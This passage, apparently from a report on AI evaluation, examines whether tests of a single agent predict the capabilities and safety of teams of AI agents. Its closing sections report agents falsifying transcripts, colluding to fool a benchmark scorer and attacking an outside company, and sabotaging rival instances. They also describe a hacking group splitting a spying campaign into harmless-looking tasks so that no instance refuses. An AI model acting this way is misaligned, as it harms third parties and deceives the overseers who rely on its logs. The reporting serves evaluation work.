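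In September 2026 a smaller study reached a similar result on household chores, such as heating an object and putting it away, in a text-based world called ALFWorld. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used one model with 7 billion parameters for everything. In the team, the model served as a planner, an executor that acts, and a critic that steps in when the executor gets stuck. The researchers used software to improve the prompts by trial and error and gave the team and the single agent the same number of model calls for this tuning.

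On 134 new chores, the single agent succeeded in 75.4% and the team in 76.9%, a difference of two chores. The two had equal budgets during tuning, but the team made 1.8 times as many calls per chore in this final test. In another run, Dylan and colleagues let the team use two to three times as much computation as the single agent, and both scored 73.9%.

If a team spends more and only ties, that is evidence against the team. Dylan and colleagues go further and say the planner and critic had no effect on the executor's decisions, but this doesn't fit their own measurements. The critic changed the executor's next action in 41% of the cases where it stepped in, though apparently without much benefit. The model was also small and had no training in teamwork. Jha and colleagues' s³ experiments showed that such training can greatly improve even smaller models, at least on a task that requires sharing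 information.

### Where teams stayed ahead

Some teams still outperform a single agent with the same budget. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran teams led by Claude Haiku 4.5 on four kinds of task and recorded the average cost. They then had a single Haiku agent reason, criticise its own answer and revise it until its cost matched that average.

The team stayed ahead on three of the four tasks: answering questions about large collections of documents, writing long survey articles from several papers, and filling in a table from many web searches. The exception was tracing a software failure to its cause, where the team scored 2.0 out of 100 and a single agent on its ordinary budget scored 3.2.

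On the survey articles, the single agent scored 26.2 with its ordinary budget and 31.3 with the team's budget, while the team scored 40.5. The larger budget therefore accounts for about a third of the team's advantage, and something about the team accounts for the rest.

The team's advantage may not come from the division of labour. The lead agent could assign work to any of six models from different companies, while the single agent had only Haiku. In a separate comparison on the web-search task, Gao and colleagues had the six models answer independently and vote, with no lead agent. The vote scored 26.7, while the Haiku-led team scored 19.1. This comparison was not part of the cost-matched test, but it suggests that access to different models matters a lot on such tasks. Gao and colleagues also chose the document questions because they suited teams, and each involved more than 24 documents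 and over 200,000 tokens of text on average. Under Tran and Kiela's theory, a team can win in this situation.

A more tightly controlled experiment by Santos in August 2026 had a less clear result. The task was to work out how value-added tax applied to 40 invented sales between European countries. Each sale required the same five decisions: the type of product, which country's tax applied, the rate, whether the sale was exempt, and whether the seller or the buyer had to pay. Santos kept the tools, checks and model the same and changed only how many workers shared these decisions.

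One worker that made all five decisions under an orchestrator got 72% of the cases right, and five workers that made one decision each got 77%. Two intermediate arrangements each got 83%. A worker with many decisions tended to go wrong early, when choosing the country, while the five narrow workers tended to go wrong at the end, when combining the earlier results. Santos then gave a single agent without an orchestrator the same number of tokens as a team. It scored 6.5 points below the leading team, but the uncertainty range included no difference. With 40 cases, only a large advantage would have shown up clearly.

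### More agents or more effort

Deployers rarely choose between one agent and a team with exactly the same budget. More often, they decide how to spend extra money, and adding agents is only one option. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) compares three options for five openly available models. In the first, the model criticises and revises its own answer up to twice. In the second, it writes three answers, then picks one. In the third, two instances debate, and a final call combines their answers. The researchers gave each method the same budget for improving its prompts, then measured how many tokens it used in the test.

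On competitive programming, self-revision raised the average score from 61.5% to 66.1%, choosing among three answers raised it to 65.7%, and debate raised it to 63.7%. Self-revision involves no division of labour or second opinion, but it did at least as well as the other two methods with fewer tokens. It used 2.1 times as many tokens as a single answer, while the other two used more than three times as many. On chess puzzles, no method had a clear advantage over a single answer.

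The effects differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. Choosing among three answers raised one model's programming score by 18 points and lowered another's by 4. On competition mathematics, debate raised Gemma 4's score by 11 points and lowered GLM 4.7 Flash's by 9.5. This variation makes it even harder to set one safety margin for teams.

Users can also spend more by raising a model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before acting. Many recent models offer settings from low to "max". *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, October 2026) directly compared effort and teams. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications, much like the booking application in the earlier example. Each model worked both alone and as a lead agent with up to five subagents at once, at medium and at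 max effort. Other agents then tested the finished applications by clicking through them, and the score is the average share of tests that an application passed.

| Model and effort | Score, alone | Score, team | Difference (95% interval) | Cost per app, alone / team | Median time, alone / team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 min |
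| GPT-6 Sol, max | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 min |

Only Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005). The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, mainly because every subagent has its own context and the software resends that context to the model with each call. At max effort, the Opus subagents together read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

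Suppose a law set its autonomy threshold at 80% on this benchmark. At medium effort, Sol would fall below the threshold alone but cross it as a team. Sol would also cross it alone at max effort, with 89.0%, which weakens the case for testing teams. Two testers could both follow a one-agent rule and reach opposite verdicts because one used medium effort and the other used max. The effort setting moved Sol's score by 11.4 points and the team moved it by 7.3 at most, so a test that fixes team size but not effort leaves the larger influence uncontrolled.

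Fixing the cost instead changes the answer again. If the law allowed $4 per application, the single agent at max effort would be too expensive, and the medium-effort team would be the only one of Sol's four setups that is both affordable and above 80%. But there may be effort levels between medium and max that Vals AI didn't try. If Sol's score rises steadily with cost between its two single-agent results, one agent that spent $3.07 would score between 83% and 85%, depending on whether we assume that each extra dollar adds the same amount or that each doubling does. The team scored 84.9% for that price. On this rough estimate, Sol's team was about as good as a single agent with the same budget, and most of its "significant" gain came from spending more.

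The highest effort isn't always the best choice either. Opus scored slightly lower alone at max effort than at medium, though the difference is small and Vals AI ran each setup only once. With a 90% threshold, Opus alone would have crossed it at medium but not at max, most likely by chance. Sol's 77.6% is also close enough to an 80% threshold that a second run might score above it. To get a reliable verdict, a tester would have to run one agent at several effort levels, repeat the runs near the threshold, and plot the scores against cost. The tester could then add a team's result to the same plot and count it as a gain from teamwork only if it lies clearly above the single agent's curve.

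### Which features of a task decide the result

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from their testing different kinds of work. The most important difference is whether an agent can finish its part without knowing what the others are doing. Teams did well on financial research, wide web searches and long collections of documents, where agents can usually work this independently. They did badly or only tied on game planning, household chores and customer conversations, because each action changes the situation for the next one.

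Web applications fall in between, and the two models in Vals AI's experiment handled the same specifications differently. Sol's lead agent split an application among parallel subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually wrote a shared agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers one group after another. Sol's teams finished sooner than a single Sol agent, while Opus's teams took longer than a single Opus agent. Whether a task can be divided well therefore depends partly on the model dividing it, so a tester can't tell just by reading the task.

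The amount of reading a task requires is probably its next most important feature. When everything relevant fits easily into one context, splitting it among agents mainly adds the risk that a message between them leaves something out. With hundreds of thousands of tokens to read, one agent is more likely to miss something, and separate contexts start to help. A better memory in the scaffold may bring some of the same benefit, as ARC Prize's two harnesses showed. The equal-cost studies haven't compared a team with a single agent that has the best available memory.

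A team's structure also affects how mistakes spread. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members never communicated and 4.4-fold in teams whose lead agent checked the results. Santos inserted one false but correctly formatted record into the tax cases. This lowered the accuracy of every arrangement, especially the teams with the narrowest roles, presumably because each worker saw too little of the case to notice the error. Teams are therefore more likely to do well on tasks where a lead agent can easily check each part than on tasks where errors are hard to spot or undo, such as changing a customer's booking.

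A problem's difficulty alone is a poor predictor of how much extra calls will help. Leins and colleagues had ratings of how hard each problem was for people. The models solved fewer of the hard problems, but the gain from extra calls didn't grow with difficulty on any of the three benchmarks. On the hardest problems, a model may not produce a single good answer, which leaves a second instance with nothing to select or improve.

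METR's time-horizon tasks mostly have the features that favour a single agent, so a team would probably do little or no better on them than a single agent with the same budget. This fits METR's finding that a plain loop and Claude Code tied. Projects that take people several weeks involve far more reading, which could favour a team, but none of these experiments gave one agent and a team the same budget on a project of that length.

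## Whether more copies bring speed or harder tasks

A team of agents can finish a project sooner than a single agent, or complete one that a single agent never would. A deployer with a deadline may pay for the speed alone, even if the team's work is no better. Suppose a project takes one agent 400 hours and a team 40. The user gets the same result earlier, but could have got it from one agent by waiting. If the single agent instead gets stuck after 100 hours, waiting longer doesn't help, and a team that finishes has done a harder task than the single agent could.

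Whether copies add speed or make harder tasks possible determines whether testing one agent can be enough for an autonomy threshold. A single-agent test with a long enough time limit would reveal any capability that copies only speed up, but it would miss a capability that only a team has, however long it ran. To tell the two apart, a tester can let the single agent run until its score stops rising, then check whether the team's final score is higher.

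Even this check depends on what counts as a single agent. A scaffold could run a team's members one at a time, saving each member's context before loading the next, and eventually get the same result as the team. So when a team beats one agent that has unlimited time, the advantage must come from keeping separate contexts and passing notes between them, not from working simultaneously. The practical comparison is with one agent that keeps working in a single context, because most people would run it that way.

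### How much faster a team finishes

If a hundred agents could divide a project without any loss, they would finish in a hundredth of the time. In practice they wait for one another, repeat work and spend time on messages. Economists who study human teams describe this loss with λ, which they call the "stepping on toes" parameter. If one agent needs T hours for a task, then for N agents:

Speed-up = N^λ

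Elapsed time = T ÷ N^λ

Total work = N × (T ÷ N^λ) = T × N^(1−λ)

When λ is 1, the agents lose nothing by working together, and when it is 0, the extra agents save no time. Understanding AI reports that Oxford researcher Toby Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ord says this is close to what economists have found for human teams.

For the 400-hour project, Ord's range gives these results:

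| | One agent | 100 agents, λ = 0.5 | 100 agents, λ = 0.7 | 100 agents, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | – | 10× | 25× | 100× |
| Elapsed time | 400 hours | 40 hours | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| Total work in agent-hours | 400 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Finished within 24 hours? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The team would therefore fail a test with a 24-hour limit at the low end of Ord's range and pass it at the high end, although the model, the project and the number of agents are the same. To finish within 24 hours, the deployer would need about 280 agents if λ is 0.5 but only 56 if it is 0.7. The difference in speed grows with the size of the team. At the low end, ten thousand agents would work 100 times as fast as one agent, and at the high end about 630 times as fast.

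Agent-hours include time that agents spend waiting, so they can overstate the cost of a run. In the booking example, six instances took two hours where one would have taken five. That is a speed-up of 2.5, or a λ of about 0.51, and it used 2.4 times as many agent-hours. The team used only twice as many tokens, because five of the six instances did nothing while the lead agent planned.

Treating λ as constant is also a simplification. If 20 of the 400 hours are spent on steps that must happen in order, such as waiting for a long experiment before designing the next one, the task will take at least 20 hours however many agents work on it. An estimate of λ from a team of five is therefore weak evidence about a team of 10,000.

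### Speed-ups in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives enough detail to calculate λ for a second model. The company tested three arrangements. In the first, an orchestrator with no search or programming tools of its own starts subagents and waits for them all to finish. In the second, three or five agents with identical tools see the whole task and message each other, and one of them submits the answer. In the third, a lead agent keeps working while up to four subagents run in the background.

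On BrowseComp, the web research benchmark, a single agent scored 84.3% with a limit of 10 million tokens. A team of five scored 85.4% in a fifth of the time, with a limit of 5 million tokens in total. The 1.1-point lead amounts to about 14 of the 1,266 questions and could easily be luck, so the main gain was speed. Although the team's limit was lower, Anthropic says the multi-agent arrangements used more tokens than the single agent.

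Five agents finishing in a fifth of the time would imply a λ of 1, meaning no loss. But the token limits probably exaggerate the team's speed-up, because on a very hard question the single agent could keep searching for 10 million tokens, while each member of the team had to stop after one million. When Anthropic compared the times question by question, the speed-ups were smaller and depended on how often earlier Claude models had answered the question correctly.

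| Task | Agents | Speed-up | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, questions that earlier models always answered | 5 | None | 0 |
| BrowseComp, questions they answered less than half the time | 5 | About 3× (median) | 0.68 |
| ProgramBench, time to reach a score of 0.6 | 3 | About 1.8× | 0.54 |

The last column is calculated from Anthropic's speed-ups (5^0.68 is about 3). The second and third values fall within Ord's range for Sol, but the first does not, because on easy questions the agents spent roughly as much time coordinating as they saved. Evidently, λ can vary widely for one model within a single benchmark, and a tester who chose mostly easy questions would conclude that teams save no time.

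In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write a working copy from scratch. The team of three was ahead of the single agent for most of the run, but by the end the single agent, the team and the lead agent with background subagents had all levelled off at about the same score. By the check described above, the team gained only speed.

The orchestrator that waits for its subagents had the highest BrowseComp score, 88.5%, with about 53 more correct answers than the single agent. That difference is too large to put down to luck, but a single agent with a limit well above 10 million tokens might have made up some of it. The orchestrator had no token limit, and Anthropic found that a single Opus 4.8 agent generally scores higher as its token limit rises.

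Anthropic calculated these times by dividing each agent's token count by a fixed processing speed and adding the measured time that tools took. This stops a busy server from distorting the comparison, but it also leaves out the queues and usage limits that a deployer may run into when starting 100 agents at once.

Opus 5.5's card covers much larger teams. According to Understanding AI, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to 10, and further agents added much less. Since the smaller teams eventually caught up with the team of 100, going from 10 to 100 agents seems to have mostly increased speed. The newsletter doesn't say that an agent working alone caught up, so going from one to 10 may have done more than increase speed. Testers should therefore record scores at several times during a run, not only at the end.

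These speed-ups also come from work that divides fairly well. In its experiments with swarms, Anthropic found that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on one another's work, as in large software projects, where dependencies keep changing as the project grows. λ may well be lower on such projects than on web searches.

### Tasks that only a team completed

A paper by researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, released on 17 September 2026, suggests instead that using more agents can do more than save time. Understanding AI reports that the researchers compared several kinds of team with individual agents, and that teams scored higher on certain benchmarks even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team ever reached the end. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress.

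Understanding AI treats the question as open because the result rests on a few examples. One unfinished task is also weak evidence of a limit. A single agent with a 5% chance of completing a task will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, and a tester could wrongly conclude that it can't do the task at all.

A larger experiment avoids this problem by running about 100 single agents on each task. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips, designing structures, writing formal proofs and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, in the Codex scaffold for 12 hours. Every task came with a scoring program that the agents could run as often as they liked. A user would have the same program and could pick the best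 attempt without a hidden answer key.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways to use 100 agents. In the first, all 100 work alone and the user keeps the best result. In the second, all 100 form one team. In the third, they form ten separate teams of ten, and the user keeps the best team's result. Each team shares a forum where any agent can post and read notes, and has no leader or assigned roles.

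| Task | One agent, average score | Team of ten, average score | Best of ten teams compared with best of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson Formalization (0–100) | 3.5 | 23.2 | +188% |
| Graph Node Classification (0–100) | 52.1 | 79.0 | +17% |
| Browser Exploit (0–16) | 3.75 | 5.40 | +17% |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (speed of chip code) | 0.72 | 1.33 | −8% |

The ten teams beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average. The clearest sign that teams offer more than speed comes from Carleson Formalization, in which agents write a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Running 100 single agents one after another and keeping the best result would take 50 days and score 19.0. An average team of ten scored 23.2 in 12 hours, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

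More time for a single agent didn't help much either. On Graph Node Classification, a machine-learning task, the average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared a forum for 6 hours used the same 12 agent-hours, and the average score rose by 5.4 points. The single agent had nearly stopped improving at a score that two agents could beat, as we would expect if the second agent added more than speed. But Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on only one task and one scaffold. A scaffold with better memory might have raised the single agent's score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

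### Why several small teams beat one large one

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a short formula. If the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve, the best of N attempts will on average score

μ + σ × a(N)

where μ is the average score of one attempt and σ is the standard deviation, or how much attempts typically differ from the average. The last term, a(N), is how many standard deviations above the average the best of N attempts usually lies. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred.

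On Graph Node Classification, single agents average 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7. Teams of ten average 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1. The formula predicts that the teams will do 12.7% better, but they did 17.0% better.

In the example, a user gains from two separate things. Working together raised the average attempt by 27 points, while choosing the best of several attempts added 13 points for the teams and would have added 30 for the single agents. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from selection and would need a very high average to make up for that. Its average wasn't high enough on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran such large teams. On all four, the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.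 Ten teams of ten beat the single large team by 8% to 30%, and on two of the tasks even the best of 100 separate agents beat it.

The formula is only a rough guide. It correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would do better on 9 of the 12 tasks. It did badly where scores were far from a bell curve, for example because many runs failed outright. It also needs an automatic scorer, because the gain from selection mostly disappears without one.

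The most awkward result for a regulator is that, at equal cost, Qwen teams beat agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on four of eight tasks. On Carleson Formalization, one Sol agent beat one Qwen team, but a user could run eight Qwen teams for the price of five Sol agents. The best of those Qwen teams scored 52.0, against 47.9 for the best Sol agent. Sol's scores were high but varied little, so extra attempts raised its best score only slightly. A test that ran each model once would have correctly ranked Sol first, but would not have shown that a user with a good scorer could get a better result from the weaker model for the same money.

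The gain from teams may shrink as models improve. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B, teams added little on tasks that single agents already did well but still helped clearly on tasks that remained hard for the model. Kim and colleagues also found that teams help less when a single agent is already good, but the DeepSeek result suggests that the gain moves to harder tasks instead of disappearing.

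### How a swarm built up one result

*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how agents pass partial results to each other in a theoretical physics study. Fractional Chern insulators are thin materials in which electrons act together as if they carried a fraction of their normal charge. An energy gap protects this state, but in known examples the gap is small, so the state survives only at very low temperatures. Swarms of up to 48 Claude Opus 5.5 agents adjusted the mathematical description of two hypothetical materials to make the gap larger, and a program checked every proposal by direct calculation.

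| Starting material | Best swarm | Six agents working separately |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Gap 10.8 times larger | 1.1 to 3.2 times larger |
| Model 2 | Gap 16.3 times larger | 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5 times larger; three agents found nothing that passed the checks |

Zhang and colleagues traced how an 18-agent swarm reached its best result on the first material. The material's description has two kinds of term, amplitude and phase. One agent enlarged the gap 1.3-fold by changing three amplitude terms. A second reached 2.4-fold by choosing phase terms more selectively. A third combined the groups of terms that six agents had found useful and ran an automated search over all of them. The search first gave 2.9-fold, then 8.1-fold at the edge of the permitted range, and finally 10.56-fold. Large gains required changing both kinds of term together, which the swarm did in 45% of its proposals and the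 separate agents did in fewer than 1%.

The swarm's main advantage was probably that an agent working on phases could see what others had learned about amplitudes. The swarm searched more widely in total, but not per agent. In the first two hours, its agents tried 38 different strategies, about two each, while two separate agents tried 6, an average of three each. A single agent prompted to vary phases and amplitudes together might have made much of the same progress, since the idea is simple once someone has had it.

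Zhang and colleagues argue that the advantage didn't come from a larger budget, because each agent in the swarm used fewer tokens than each agent working alone. But that doesn't make the totals equal, since 18 agents that each used half as many tokens as a single agent would together use nine times as many. A fairer comparison would give one agent the whole swarm's tokens, or at least pick the best of 18 separate agents instead of six. On the second material, the best of the six reached 11.5, so a larger sample might have come closer to 16.3. Luck is a less likely explanation for the difference on the first material, where the best of the six reached only 3.2.

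Every result so far comes from work that a program or an answer key can check. Open-ended research can't be checked this way, and the little evidence about it is less encouraging. In a study that Kirgis and colleagues released in July 2026, CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that a rerun in Codex produced nearly all the same kinds of failure. The rerun covered one of the two papers and used GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently in its multi-agent ultra mode. If so, extra agents didn't fix the failures, but a test on one paper can't rule out that a larger or better organised team would do better.

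### Diminishing returns and models of AI research

The benefit of running more copies matters most in the debate over whether AI could speed up its own development. If AI systems can do AI research, a company could run millions of them, and each improvement might bring the next one sooner. Naam argues that this feedback loop is much weaker than many forecasts assume. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but thinks they add little to what he calls intelligence, the ability to solve harder problems.

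Naam describes several ways returns can diminish. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. With a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1, 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, because each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount, such as five points on a test. In the weakest case, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the score may stop rising. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams so far fits one of the last two patterns, though he says there is less data than he would like.

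The formula from Wang and colleagues supports him here, even though their paper recommends using more agents. Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the expected best result by about 0.97 standard deviations, going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.61. Teamwork raises the average, but growing a team from 64 agents to 100 lowered it. Their best method kept improving up to 100 agents, the most they tried, but the formula gives no reason to expect dramatically better results from 10,000.

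The growth models that Naam criticises use very different assumptions. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling the effective amount of research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, for equally advanced software. The table extends each assumption to a hundredfold increase and compares it with Ord's range.

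| Assumption | Exponent | Effect of doubling | Effect of a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's low estimate | 0.5 | 1.4× | 10× |
| Ord's high estimate | 0.7 | 1.6× | 25× |
| Eth and Davidson | 1 | 2× | 100× |
| Chan and colleagues | About 1.4 | 2.6× | About 570× |

The rows measure slightly different things. Ord's estimate concerns how quickly a team finishes a task, while Chan and colleagues' assumption concerns how quickly a whole field improves its software. "Effective" labour can also include better researchers as well as more of them. Even so, a factor of 10 and a factor of 570 would lead to very different forecasts. An exponent above 1 would mean researchers make one another more productive as their number grows, but the teams of 100 agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment showed the opposite.

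Naam's case also has weaknesses. Much of the evidence about harder problems consists of test scores, which can't rise above 100%. Going from 90% to 95% adds only five points but halves the number of failures, so a flattening curve may partly reflect the scale. More importantly, the growth models depend on how fast research moves, and Naam accepts that more copies bring speed. He replies that self-improvement would need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubts that more copies of today's models would produce them. He may be right, but the physics swarm found something that its authors consider new, in a field where they could check it. No experiment has yet measured how often a large team makes such discoveries compared with a small one.

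AI research also has its own limits on speed. Naam points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew by only 60%. If tokens were the only input, the exponent would be about 0.1, far below Ord's range. But experiments also need chips and time to run, and the extra tokens didn't all go to teams of agents, so the figure reflects bottlenecks in the laboratory more than how well agents cooperate.

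Understanding AI describes how a gain in speed could still lead to a gain in capability, since a swarm that runs AI experiments faster can make the next model smarter without becoming smarter itself. OpenAI's Noam Brown doesn't expect swarms to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, though he didn't rule out a factor of three. If agents' labour were the only bottleneck, tripling the speed would take nine times as many agents with a λ of 0.5, and about five times as many with a λ of 0.7. A sustained threefold acceleration would be well past the twofold threshold in Anthropic's policy, even if each agent in the swarm could do only the tasks it could have done alone.

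## Whether tests of one instance predict what groups do

A model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. A firm might test one instance on a hundred jobs, see it refuse every improper request, and then run fifty instances that talk to one another. The test is a good guide to how the fifty will behave only if groups have no tendencies that their members lack alone, and if the test really involved one instance, which testers have usually assumed.

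### One agent compared with an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 business tasks. In ten, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Each of these tasks drew on a real case in which a US agency had accused a company of breaking the law in pursuit of the same goal. In the other two, programmers built a news recommender and a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the programmers could save money by missing cases.

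A language model graded the proposals for business value and, separately, for how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business value but scored 2.92 points lower on the seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers left refusals out. People who rated 74 of the proposals found the same kind of gap.

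When one member of the consultancy refused to help, the others stopped emailing it and continued with the willing members. A team can thus work around a refusal that would end the job for a single agent. Shen and colleagues also found that agents given a narrow part of the task tended to lose track of the ethical limits on the whole, and that adding reviewers did not eliminate this problem.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that exploited the same weakness on purpose. The group had Claude split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other instances. If a tester had given one instance the whole request, it might well have refused.

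Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and tested five models, all from 2025. They don't claim that every model shows the gap. Their result is a good reason to test teams separately, but we can't infer from it how often an ordinary team would behave worse than its members.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers a wider range of group behaviour. Only two of the six experiments in the table compare groups with agents that worked alone.

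| Experiment | Agents | Result | Comparison with agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | 45 | 266 flaws | 21 flaws, with fewer tokens and a narrower search |
| Choosing between two options when each agent knows different facts | 4 | Right in about 85% of runs with Mythos 5, 17–36% with other models | Nearly 100% for one agent with all the facts |
| Building a fantasy game | 10 to 80 | Poor games from every group | None |
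| Moving one program to three different languages | 3 | Sabotage with every model | None |
| Sharing a job queue | Not stated | 2.4 million requests in one run, 117 jobs accepted | None |
| Setting prices as rival sellers | 3 to 8 | Agreed minimum prices by round 3 | None |

The group of 45 agents searching for flaws shared a forum, checked one another's findings and chose where to look in 15 open-source projects. The independent agents each searched an assigned section of code. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token, but only 12 flaws were on both lists. The independent agents' results therefore predicted fairly well how productive the group would be in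 that code, but not which flaws it would find.

Tests of one instance failed most clearly to predict group performance on the decision task. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the better one. For most models, groups chose the better option less than half the time, because the discussion settled on what everyone already knew. One instance given all the facts would have scored almost perfectly, so testing it alone would not have revealed this problem.

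Anthropic told three instances to move the same program to different programming languages without telling them about each other. Over four hours, they shut down each other's processes, blocked each other's accounts and disguised their own programs. Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out, or never reached a settlement. Some agents running Mythos models locked out their rivals before making peace, so a truce doesn't mean that the run went smoothly.

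A single agent on this job would have had nobody to fight, but Anthropic could have tested one instance against a simple script that kept undoing its work. If the instance had sabotaged the script too, the tendency would belong to the model, and a test of one instance could detect it. In the pricing experiment, the sellers matched each other's prices to the penny even when they had no private way to talk. That experiment also had no run in which one agent faced scripted sellers, so we can't tell how much of the matching required a group.

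Anthropic used scripted partners in another experiment. One instance made decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. This tests how an agent deals with others, although only one instance of the model is running.

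Some group failures happen because every instance makes the same choice. In the job-queue experiment, agents with no other way to coordinate checked the queue 30 times a second. At that rate, one agent would need about 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, but a group could send them in minutes. A tester could have seen this behavior in a single instance and worked out the effect of every copy doing it. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

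Results from groups also go out of date quickly. In the game experiment, 80 agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted with each other. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Anthropic doesn't report a game built by one agent, so these figures show which models coordinate better but not whether using a group was better than using one agent.

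### When isolated agents find each other

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of hacking skill with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which was not involved in running the test.

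Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they had started looking for ways to cheat. Together they tried to find a method that would fool the automated scorer on any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part. Agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them.

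OpenAI planned to run one instance on each attempt, so an operator with the same plan and a legal limit of one instance could have reported in good faith that it was complying. The count is about 1,200 if it covers the agents that used the message board, and about 700 if it covers those that joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran an internal OpenAI model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

This weakens one of the main arguments for testing a single instance, that the logs show whether a run kept to the limit. OpenAI had logs, but three outside investigators needed six days at its offices and about $400,000 in computing credits to work out what had happened. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Because there was too much text for people to read, METR relied heavily on other AI agents to read it, and these sometimes made mistakes, so its figures are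 estimates.

Running the instances at different times may not keep them apart either. Anderson reports that during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. If instances in one run can leave notes that instances in the next will find, six attempts at a task are not six independent measurements. Cutting off internet access would help but would also rule out tasks that need web research.

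Small tests can also miss rare behaviour that matters a lot in a large group. Suppose one instance in 5,000 would set up a message board, and other instances would then join it. A test of 100 isolated instances would have only a 2% chance of including one that starts a board, while a group of 20,000 would have a 98% chance. These numbers are invented, but the July agents set up at least two boards within about five hours of each other, and the agent that set up the second didn't know about the first.

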